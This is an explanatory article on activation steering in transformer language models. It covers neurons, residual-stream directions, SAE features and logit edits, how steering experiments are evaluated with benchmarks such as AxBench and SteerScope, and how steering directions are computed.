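# Choosing Internal Features for Controlling Language Models

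## The parts of a language model that can be used to control it

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. People usually change a model's output by rewording its input or training it further. They can also change numbers inside the model while it runs, without changing the input or the trained weights, which researchers call steering. Typical aims are to make a model answer an English question in French, multiply instead of add, or give a hotel review a warmer tone.

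The practical difficulty is choosing what to change. A handle is any internal quantity that someone deliberately changes to alter the model's behaviour. The four kinds that matter here are single neurons, directions in the residual stream, features found by a sparse autoencoder, and logits. All of them lie on the path that a token takes through the network, and what each can do depends on where it is on that path.

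### From a token to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the type that generates text from left to right. For example, in *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", at a probability of 92%.

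The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table called the embedding matrix. In Gemma-3-4B-it, each vector has 2,560 numbers. The vectors then pass through 34 layers, and the running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. The term comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), whose central point is that each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, and each addition stays in place unless a later layer cancels it. Steering is possible because a vector that a person adds enters the same sum as the vectors added by layers, and later layers process the total.

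Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the current position's residual stream. Without attention, nothing about "Dallas" could reach the final token, "is", where the model makes its prediction. The feed-forward part, also called the MLP, then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by an input matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by an output matrix to return to the width of the residual stream. In modern models, a normalisation step before each part rescales the vector to a standard size.

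After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a logit, its score as the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

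If one treats the scale of the final normalisation as a constant, a logit is the sum of one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the embedding, because the parts add their outputs and the unembedding is linear. These terms cover only direct effects on the logit. A component in layer 5 can also affect it by changing what layer 20 computes, and for many behaviours this indirect effect is the important one.

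### The four handles

Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word neuron for one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer, taken after the nonlinear function. The output of the whole feed-forward layer is a sum over its neurons, and neuron *u* contributes

nᵤ wᵤ

where nᵤ is the neuron's activation, a number that varies with the context, and wᵤ is its write vector, a row of the output matrix that stays the same in every context. Raising the activation from 1 to 5 adds exactly 4wᵤ to the residual stream. Whoever steers with a neuron can choose the amount but has to accept the direction.

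Some papers also use "neuron" for a single coordinate of the residual stream, which differs from a neuron in a feed-forward layer. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no general reason for a single coordinate to represent anything. In a feed-forward layer, the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, so a rotation there would change the computation. Researchers say such a layer has a privileged basis, which makes its individual neurons more likely to be meaningful but doesn't guarantee that they are.

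A residual direction is a vector v in residual-stream space that someone takes to stand for a concept or behaviour. Steering with it means replacing the activation h by

h′ = h + αv

where α is the dose. One simple way to get v is to run two contrasting prompts, say a sentence in French and the same sentence in English, and subtract one activation from the other. Nothing ties v to any particular neuron. Equally, nothing ensures that an arbitrary v corresponds to anything in the model's own computation.

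Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, produce candidate directions without anyone naming a concept first. An SAE is a separate small network, trained on recorded activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. As Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, set it out, the encoder computes an activation for each feature *i*, and the decoder rebuilds the original vector from these:

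aᵢ = σ(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder vector, dᵢ is its decoder direction, bᵢ and b are constants, and σ is a function that, together with the training penalty, keeps nearly all activations at zero. The dictionaries that Arad and colleagues used for Google's Gemma 2 models have about 16,000 features per layer. To amplify a feature, they add *s* times a_max, the largest feature activation present, to its activation, which moves the reconstruction by s·a_max·dᵢ. Steering with an SAE feature therefore amounts to adding a residual direction. But the reconstruction ĥ never matches h perfectly, so a procedure that passes ĥ onwards also discards whatever the SAE failed to capture. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this remainder can affect the model's behaviour. Adding s·a_max·dᵢ to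 the original h avoids the loss.

The last handle is the logit itself. For a token *t* with unembedding vector uₜ, and with h now the activation after the last layer,

zₜ = uₜ · norm(h), and steering sets zₜ′ = zₜ + β

which multiplies the token's odds by e to the power β. With β = 2 the factor is about 7.4, enough to lift a token from 10% to 45%. The effect on the next token is exact and predictable. But the change comes after all the layers have finished, so it can influence the rest of the text only through the token that the software picks.

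### Polysemanticity and superposition

In large language models, it seems rare for a neuron to match one clean feature, such as French, multiplication or cheerfulness, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an early count by Geva and colleagues (2020), who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Turning up a polysemantic neuron for one of its patterns also increases its contribution to the others.

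The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 2,560 dimensions can hold only 2,560 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are almost perpendicular. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, though one active feature will then look like slight activity in others. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that they are rarely active together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks with five features and only two dimensions. When the features were often active, the trained network represented only the two most important, at right angles. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them in overlapping directions. Superposition would also be very useful in large models, where many neurons write into the same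 residual stream. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. According to the 2021 paper, by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written into the stream as it has dimensions.

Shi and colleagues give a simple example with three features, represented by unit vectors in a plane at 120° to each other, so that the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the feature values exactly. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish this state from one in which no feature is active. Steering by adding twice the first vector raises the first reading by 2 and lowers each of the other two by 1. These unintended changes, or collateral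 effects, occur before any later layer acts.

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. If two features lie on two perpendicular neuron axes and the arrangement is rotated by 45°, both neurons respond to both features, yet the feature directions remain perpendicular and do not interfere. Neurons can also become polysemantic in networks with spare capacity. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. This uncertainty matters less than it might seem when choosing which part of a model to control, because the right direction fits a feature better than any single neuron in either case. The direction isolates the feature completely if rotation is the cause, but some interference remains if superposition is.

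However, directions are no easier to label correctly. The survey reviews a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual coordinates of BERT, an older language model, and asked annotators to look for a common pattern. The annotators found one for 80% of the coordinates, 82% of randomly chosen directions, and 14% of random sets of sentences, so a convincing description of what activates a direction is weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

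### Adding, clamping, scaling and ablating

For a two-dimensional activation h = (2, 1) and a direction v = (0.6, 0.8) of length 1, the dot product h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 measures how much of v the activation contains. The four common operations change that amount in different ways.

| Operation | Formula | New activation | Amount along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Add, with α = 3 | h + 3v | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |
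| Clamp to 4 | h + (4 − h·v)v | (3.2, 2.6) | 4 |
| Scale by one half | h − ½(h·v)v | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 |
| Ablate (project out) | h − (h·v)v | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Adding shifts every activation by the same vector, while clamping sets every activation to the same level along v. For example, the activation (−1, 2) contains only 1 unit of v. Subtracting 2v removes the direction exactly from h but leaves −1 unit in this activation, whereas projection leaves zero in both. Removing v can also interfere with other concepts. If a different concept lies along (0, 1), which overlaps with v by 0.8, ablating v from h changes the reading for that concept from 1 to −0.6.

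A neuron or an SAE feature can be controlled with the same operations, by raising its activation, setting it to a chosen value, multiplying it, or setting it to zero. Some researchers ablate by substituting the average activation instead of zero. Zeroing an SAE feature removes only its own contribution, aᵢdᵢ, while projecting out its decoder direction dᵢ removes everything along that direction, including what overlapping features contribute.

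Operations can be combined. Zahedi and colleagues define a swap that removes the component along the direction for an old word and adds *s* times that amount along the direction for a new one. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at the token "Dallas", in layer 21 with *s* = 4, changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which had a probability of 89%.

Doses from different papers are rarely comparable because they use different scales. The plain formula multiplies v directly by α. When Zahedi and colleagues simply push an activation towards a word, they express the dose as a fraction of the activation's length, while Arad and colleagues express it as a multiple of the largest feature activation. A strength of 4 may be mild on one scale and destructive on another. Because the model normalises the residual stream before each part reads it, the size of the added vector relative to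 h is more informative than its absolute size.

### The logit lens

The model applies its unembedding only after the last layer, but anyone with access to the activations can apply it earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) did this with GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* and named the technique the logit lens. It skips the remaining layers, passes an intermediate activation through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, and lists the tokens with the highest logits. In GPT-2, the early layers often gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of the right part of speech, and the later ones converged on the final answer, often well before the last layer. This probably works because layers add to the residual stream rather than replace it, so vectors at different depths stay in roughly the same coordinates.

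The lens also works on fixed vectors, such as a neuron's write vector or an SAE feature's decoder direction, and lists the tokens that each vector directly promotes. Arad and colleagues applied it to a layer-22 feature in Gemma 2 and obtained five variants of the word "hair".

The logit lens can miss a lot of the information in a model. When nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the lens's top prediction only in the last few layers. The model must have stored some information about the word in earlier layers in a form that the lens could not decode. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the lens's ranking.

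Other lenses try to correct for this. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change at a given layer affects the output on average, after passing through all the layers above. Each lens supplies its own direction for a word. Zahedi and colleagues found that the logit lens direction makes the model output the word, while the Jacobian direction changes which word later layers process. In prompts asking for the capital of a country, they pushed the activation at the last token towards a wrong capital. The logit lens direction succeeded for at least 90% of items from layer 7 onwards, but the Jacobian direction did so only from layer 28. When they instead swapped one country for another at the country's own token, the Jacobian direction produced the new country's capital in 73% of pairs at layer 20, against 2% for the logit lens direction.

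### Reading and writing

Reading a feature means inferring something about the text from the feature's activity, and writing to it means changing that activity to change the output. For every part of a model that can be used to control it, success at one does not imply success at the other.

In questions like the Dallas prompt, the name of the state is readable in the residual stream at the city's token as early as layer 7, and swapping it there redirected the answer in 92–98% of cases. The state is also readable at the last token, shortly before the answer appears, but Zahedi and colleagues found that the model does not use it there.

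A feature that detects a concept may not control it well, partly because reading and writing can use different vectors. A neuron has one set of weights that determines when it activates and a different vector that it writes. An SAE feature has an encoder vector for reading and a decoder direction for writing, and Arad and colleagues found that features that closely track the input seldom steer the output well. A residual direction v can be used both to read (h · v) and to write (h + αv), but it may still be a by-product of the computation that no later layer uses.

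Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared how well features detect concepts with how well they change behaviour. They used ten open-weight models and 15 tasks, including language identity, positive or negative emotion, and grammatical person. They built the features from two main kinds of evidence, activations and gradients, which measure how small internal changes would affect the model's error on a given word. Features built from activations were best at detecting a concept, while those built from gradients were best at changing behaviour. Timing may explain part of the difference. The activations for "he" and "she" differ only once the word is in the text, but an intervention has to act before the model produces the word, and a gradient can be taken at that earlier point.

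Suppressing a concept and introducing it can also require different interventions. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) ranked individual coordinates of the residual stream by how well their signs detect a concept and by how strongly they drive the model to output it. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. Flipping the signs of the coordinates that best detected a concept lowered the logits of its words by 5 to 22 on average, depending on the model, but this took several hundred flips. Forcing the same coordinates towards the concept had no effect. Bringing the concept into the text required adding a different pattern, derived from the unembedding matrix, which worked in 60–77% of attempts.

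Adjusting one part of a model can also change more of its behavior than intended. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that models represent agreeing with a user because a statement is true and merely going along with the user in distinct subspaces of the residual stream. A single direction computed from both could not shift one without the other. Adjusting separate attention heads may allow finer control than adding a vector to the whole stream did.

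## Defining the control task and measuring success

"Make the hotel reviews warmer" could mean adding warmth to neutral reviews, removing gushing phrases, switching from a formal to a friendly register, or setting the warmth at a particular level. These are different tasks, and a feature that does one well may fail at another. Starting with a feature because it is labeled "warmth" also leaves no standard for judging whether it works. It is better to first write down what the model does now, what it should do instead, on which prompts, and which of its other abilities must stay the same.

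### Four kinds of task

Inducing a concept means adding it to text that would otherwise lack it, so it only makes sense if the concept can still increase. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) graded traits from 0 to 100, first without steering and then at a high steering dose. It called a trait "natural" if it started at 70 or above and steering added no more than 10 points, and "steerable" if it started lower and rose by at least 10. A third group gave no usable signal, sometimes because the model refused to write the examples needed to build the steering direction.

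Success also depends on how specific the target is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested broad targets, such as high enthusiasm, and very specific ones, such as using the word "hooray". On Gemma-2-9B, a simple difference-in-means direction (the average activation with the concept minus the average without it) scored 2.92 out of 4 on broad sentiment targets and 0.08 on the specific ones. Prompting scored 3.18 on the broad targets and 2.99 on the specific ones.

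Some targets also depend on knowledge. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering scored 90.8 out of 100 on personality traits, against 87.9 for prompting. On imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, it scored only 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. They argue that steering can shift a tendency the model already has, but struggles to supply facts that are not already active in the context.

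Removing a concept by subtraction can have side effects. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that subtracting a concept's contribution from the logits lowers the logits of tokens the concept promotes, as intended, but raises those of tokens it opposes, and these unrelated tokens can dominate the text. Subtracting only the positive contributions avoids this problem. Removal also needs its own tests, because a model that produces gibberish would pass a test that only checks whether the concept is absent.

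Switching a model from one mode to another, such as from addition to multiplication, requires it to stop using the old mode and start using the new one while keeping the content intact. A model that stops adding but gives a wrong product has not switched. It therefore helps to count three outcomes separately: correct answers in the new mode, answers still in the old mode, and answers in neither.

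Adjusting the degree of a behaviour is the most demanding control task, because the behaviour has to change smoothly with the strength of the intervention. Some interventions can't do this. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), the effect of a scaling factor on the model's activations levelled off almost immediately, so it worked like an on/off switch, but changing the number of steered layers gave a gradual response. A gradual response can be calibrated. *Persona Dosing* (2026) measured trait expression at several doses on one set of questions, fitted a curve that never decreases, and inverted it to find the dose for a requested score. Across seven traits and three models, the measured score missed the requested one by 4.7 to 6.2 points on average, counting only requested scores that each model could reach.

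### Running the test

The result of a steering experiment can depend on the strength tested, so testing only one strength can be misleading. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model at six strengths. Compared with no steering, the effect passed the study's significance test in both directions only at strengths 16 and 32. At 8 only the negative direction passed, and at 4 neither did. Very high strengths can mislead for a different reason. Bas and Novak found that as strength increased, trait expression usually rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout.

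Not every behaviour has such a peak. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found one for two of five traits. For a third, eagerness to use tools, intermediate doses made performance worse and high doses pushed the model into a new, stable pattern. For the last two, higher doses made the model less likely to ask the user questions but did not lead it to do anything else instead. Neither the length of the vector nor the accuracy of the probe it came from predicted which pattern would appear, so running the sweep seems to be the only way to find out.

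A sweep doesn't have to use much compute. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) first tried whole-number doses from 1 to 5 at two layers, then steps of 0.1 around the best one. At each stage it kept the setting with the highest trait score among those scoring at least 75 on coherence. The coarse stage used only five questions per setting, which saves compute but makes the scores noisy. Two handles are better compared at equal coherence than at equal doses. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) searches for the dose at which each method reaches the same coherence and compares trait expression there.

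The sweep also needs a control, usually a random vector of the same length, because adding any large vector may change the output. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), which steered Gemma-2-9B towards using analogies, random vectors left the combined score at about 3.22 at every strength, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. Subtracting the analogy vector on prompts that naturally invite analogies lowered the analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, however, the random vector alone lowered the target measure by 6.6 points at strength 16 and 7.8 at strength 32, so a fair comparison uses a random vector at the same strength. One random vector is also a small sample. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) averaged ten and plotted their spread as a band, which shows the strength at which a real effect moves outside it.

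A steering vector can beat even a good random control without having a specific effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared the vector for a target task with other vectors of equal length. In Llama, the target vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, and none of the others exceeded 0.085. In Qwen, the target vector scored 0.544 and a random one 0.175, but three comparison vectors that were not random scored between 0.612 and 0.665.

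For a switching task, a vector for the rival target is a natural control, and a stricter one than a random vector. It is stricter because, as *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) explains, two vectors built from similar instructions share whatever those instructions have in common, and a random vector lacks it. If a "French" vector and a "German" vector both make a model abandon English, that result does not yet show that the French vector represents French.

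Researchers also build control directions from the real examples after randomly swapping which example in each pair counts as positive. These controls have the opposite weakness, because some still point largely towards the real direction by chance. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *SteerCheck* that a quarter of such controls had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

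Success has to be measured on prompts that were not used to build the direction or choose the dose. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) split its 100 items in half for this reason. It also ran the model at a dose of zero to catch differences caused by the software rather than by steering. Held-out prompts are more informative when some differ in kind from those used to build the direction. For traits such as formality and politeness, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) set aside 50 prompts that included new topics and genres.

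Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, combined most of these steps for seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. He built difference-in-means directions from contrasting answers, chose a layer, and tried nine doses from −2 to 2. He chose the dose with the largest effect among those that kept the loss of accuracy within a fixed limit on three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science questions and common sense. He then tested this setting, unchanged, on new questions. Steering moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.5 percentage points on the selection data and 12.4 on the new data, so the target effect was almost unchanged. Three kinds of experimental control had almost no effect on this probability, including random directions that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts just as much as steering did.

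The damage limits held up less well. With an allowed loss of 1 point, only 24 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had any usable dose, and only 9 of those passed both tests on new data. With 3 points, 40 of 55 passed. Some of the failures at 1 point may come from the small number of questions rather than real damage. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K, which was not one of the three benchmarks, fell by 10 points on average, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. A check on unrelated abilities can therefore miss damage to abilities it doesn't test, although *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) suggests that people can predict many side effects in advance.

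If the task is to change what a model writes, success has to be measured on written answers. Raj's main tests were multiple choice, and the results did not always hold for free text. Steering towards or away from sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) changed written answers in the intended direction, but steering either towards or away from hallucination raised the hallucination score slightly.

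### The AxBench score

The best-known benchmark for doing so is AxBench, from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. It asks a model to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A second language model then gives the answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: C for how well it includes the concept, I for how well it relates to the instruction, and F for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

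score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 have a harmonic mean of 3 / (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5, a little below their ordinary average of 1.67. If any rating is zero, the score is zero. An answer that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" forty times may get 2 for the concept, but its zero for fluency makes the whole score zero, while its ordinary average would still be above zero.

The single number doesn't show which rating was low. Concept, instruction and fluency ratings of 2, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 2 both give 1.5, although the first answer drifts off the instruction and the second barely mentions the concept. The three ratings are therefore worth reporting separately. When the goal is to remove a concept, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) replaces the concept rating with 2 minus that rating, so that absence earns the full score. The fluency rating is then important for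 catching gibberish.

Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions, chose the strength that worked best on five of them, and scored it on the other five. They also measured how well each method detects the concept in text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection |
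|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small added matrices) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.917 |
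| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting and fine-tuning scored well above every simple method of control through internal features. SAE features had a mean score of 0.165, which would result if about one answer in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero, so they typically failed on at least one rating. The linear probe was among the best methods in the detection column but among the worst for control, which supports the earlier point that reading a feature and writing to it are different.

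The low score for SAE features partly reflects how Wu and colleagues chose them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) came close to the LoRA score in *Steering LLMs?* after using supervision to select and label features. Feature selection is a less likely explanation for the gap between difference in means and ReFT-r1. Both methods add a single direction to the residual stream, and training that direction for the task more than doubled the score.

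### SteerScope

AxBench measures only two things besides the concept. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces SteerScope, which compares 23 methods on 15 metrics, using Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. One metric is the AxBench concept rating. Eleven measure side effects: relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, exact instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. The last three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much the choice of examples matters.

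Yang and colleagues combine the side effects by expressing each change as a fraction of that metric's full range and averaging these fractions. A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of a metric's full range.

Their main finding is that no activation method had a stronger target effect than a concept-specific prompt without also causing greater side effects. The strongest activation method they highlight, A-PSR, trains directions at every layer to imitate a prompt's effect and varies their strength from token to token. It raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

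The 23 methods fall into four families: eight that need no optimisation, including difference in means and SAE features; nine that train the intervention directly; two that use a shared network to generate the intervention from a description of the concept; and four baselines that use prompts or fine-tuning. The table gives examples from each family for Gemma-2-9B, on English prompts and at each method's best overall dose. All figures are changes on the 0–2 rating scales.

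| Family | Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines | Concept-specific prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | Fixed instruction | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| | LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Trained | A-PSR, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | S-PSR, one layer | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Shared network | HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| No optimisation | Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
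| | SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Control | Random direction | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The trained methods performed well. On these prompts, A-PSR raised the harmonic-mean score by 1.18, compared with 1.03 for the concept-specific prompt, so it would have ranked first in a study that used only the AxBench score. The methods without optimisation did much worse. The SAE feature lowered the relevance and fluency scores each by more than it raised the concept score.

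The composite gives all eleven side effects equal weight, so Yang and colleagues recalculated it with a million random weightings. No method beat the prompt on both counts at once in 99.8% of the weightings for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger one. When they favoured weightings that concentrate on a few metrics, these figures fell to 89% and 92%. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects therefore has a modest chance of finding an activation method that beats the prompt on both counts.

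The target effect usually persisted in other languages, but the side effects tended to grow. On the smaller model, 11 of the 13 methods with a substantial effect reduced relevance more in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish than in English. Difference in means and HyperSteer kept a relatively large part of their effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR needed many more.

Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities. On the smaller model, some directions raised accuracy on the knowledge test, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This suggests that the concept and the ability overlap inside the model, since a generic disturbance would have had a similar effect either way.

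### When an internal handle is worth using

Given these results, it is sensible to try a prompt first when bringing a concept into text. Prompting needs no access to the model's activations, and it had the best balance of effect and damage in SteerScope. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* found that prompting was also the best approach overall for suppressing concepts. To be worth using, an internal feature has to offer something that a prompt lacks.

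Adjustable strength is the best candidate for an advantage over prompting. In SteerScope, the concept-specific prompt gave a gain of 1.08 with almost no loss of relevance, and the fixed instruction gave 1.45 with a large loss, but the wording offers no way to set a strength between them. Writing a number into the prompt helps only a little. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a model for styles at levels from 1 to 7, as in "formality: 2/7". Each extra level raised the perceived intensity by only 0.32 on average, where perfect control would give 1. They then computed how much a phrase such as "in a formal tone" changed the log-probability of each token, and multiplied that change by an adjustable factor. This raised the average increase per level to 0.61. Their method acts on output probabilities, not activations, so the result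 supports adjustable strength in general more than it supports any particular direction or feature.

An intervention on activations can also be brief. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steered OLMo 3 7B only at the start of each response, which kept most of the effect on refusal and reduced general ability less than steering throughout. SteerScope's composite scores may therefore overstate the side effects of a more careful schedule.

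SteerScope's conclusion also rests on a narrow set of models and tasks. Both models belong to the Gemma 2 family, which dates from 2024, and the larger has only 9 billion parameters. The tasks all involve inducing a concept, so they provide little evidence about switching an arithmetic operator or setting a level of formality. Neither SteerScope nor AxBench tests a plain change to one token's logit.

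The choice of layer may matter most when using a simple direction. SteerScope steered at layer 20 in both models, except for a few methods that act on several layers. Layer 20 is about halfway through the larger model but three-quarters of the way through the smaller one. In AxBench, difference in means scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.178 at layer 20. In the larger model, it scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. A poor SteerScope result on the smaller model is therefore a weak reason to reject a direction that could be applied at an earlier layer.

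## Choosing a direction in the residual stream

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tried six ways of turning labelled examples into one vector to add to the residual stream. They used the same layers and training set for all six, yet the average steering scores ranged from 0.026 to 0.543 out of 2. The methods differ mainly in what they optimise, and most don't optimise the model's output.

### Ways to compute a direction

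Suppose we want a model to answer in French, and we have recorded its activations at one layer on a hundred English sentences and their French translations. The simplest way to choose a direction is difference in means, which subtracts the average English activation from the average French one. Papers that steer with this vector often call the method contrastive activation addition, or CAA. The two averages lie further apart along this direction than along any other. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) shows that the difference in means is exactly right in the idealised case where every French activation differs from its English partner by the same vector. A trained classifier may only approximate that vector.

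A linear probe is a classifier that computes w · h, where w is a weight vector and h is an activation, and turns the result into a probability that the text is French. Training adjusts w until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. People then reuse w for steering by adding it to an activation, but training optimizes w only to separate the two classes and doesn't account for the effect of adding it.

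The first principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers two versions. One finds the main direction of variation among the differences between paired activations, and the other finds it among the activations themselves, after subtracting each pair's midpoint. The direction of greatest variation may be unrelated to the concept. In the idealised case above, the differences are all identical, so a standard principal component analysis, which subtracts the average first, would find no variation. A principal component also has no sign, since v and −v describe the same axis. EasySteer therefore checks which class has the higher average along v and flips the vector if necessary, because otherwise a "French" vector could make the model more English.

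The remaining option is to train the vector w on the model's output. Wu and colleagues' supervised steering vector adds w to the activation h at every token and adjusts w to make the desired responses as probable as possible. Their ReFT-r1 also uses w to read how strongly the concept is present at each token. The reading is h · w, with negative values set to zero, and the average of the *k* largest readings in the text sets how much of w to add. Training raises the probability of the desired text and penalises readings outside the top *k*. Such an intervention is called rank-one because it changes activations only along a single direction.

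ReFT-r1 had the best score of the six and the supervised steering vector the worst, so training on the output does not guarantee success. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning to detect and steer together helps. The supervised vector was also the only one they did not fix at length 1, so their standard doses may not have suited it.

Difference in means is a sensible first choice because it needs no training and came second of the six. If it falls short, a trained vector is worth the extra work and can help diagnose the failure. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) includes a directly optimised direction for this purpose. If even the trained vector can't produce the behaviour, the problem is probably with adding a fixed vector, and a better way of computing the direction won't solve it.

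### Why the best classifier can be a poor steering direction

A probe can become more accurate by using dimensions unrelated to the concept. For example, activations might have only two coordinates. French text raises the first coordinate by 1 and doesn't change the second. Sentence length shifts both coordinates by the same amount, which has a variance of 1, and each coordinate also has independent noise with a variance of 0.1.

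The difference in means is (1, 0). Ranking texts by the first coordinate alone places a random French text above a random English one 75% of the time, because sentence length also affects that coordinate. Subtracting the second coordinate cancels most of this effect. The best linear classifier points along (0.74, −0.67) and ranks the texts correctly 95% of the time. It is worse for steering, because adding one unit of it supplies only 0.74 units of the French change and also moves the second coordinate by −0.67, which alters what the model represents about sentence length.

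In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) described how logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, can miss the truth direction. When that direction overlaps with another feature's direction, the trained classifier tilts away from it, which reduces interference from that feature. They found that difference in means classified true and false statements about as accurately as logistic regression, and that its directions had more causal influence on the model's output.

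A single formula connects the two kinds of direction:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance matrix within each class, which describes how the coordinates vary together, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the formula corrects fully for correlated noise and gives a strong classifier. As λ grows, the correction weakens and the direction of w approaches that of Δμ.

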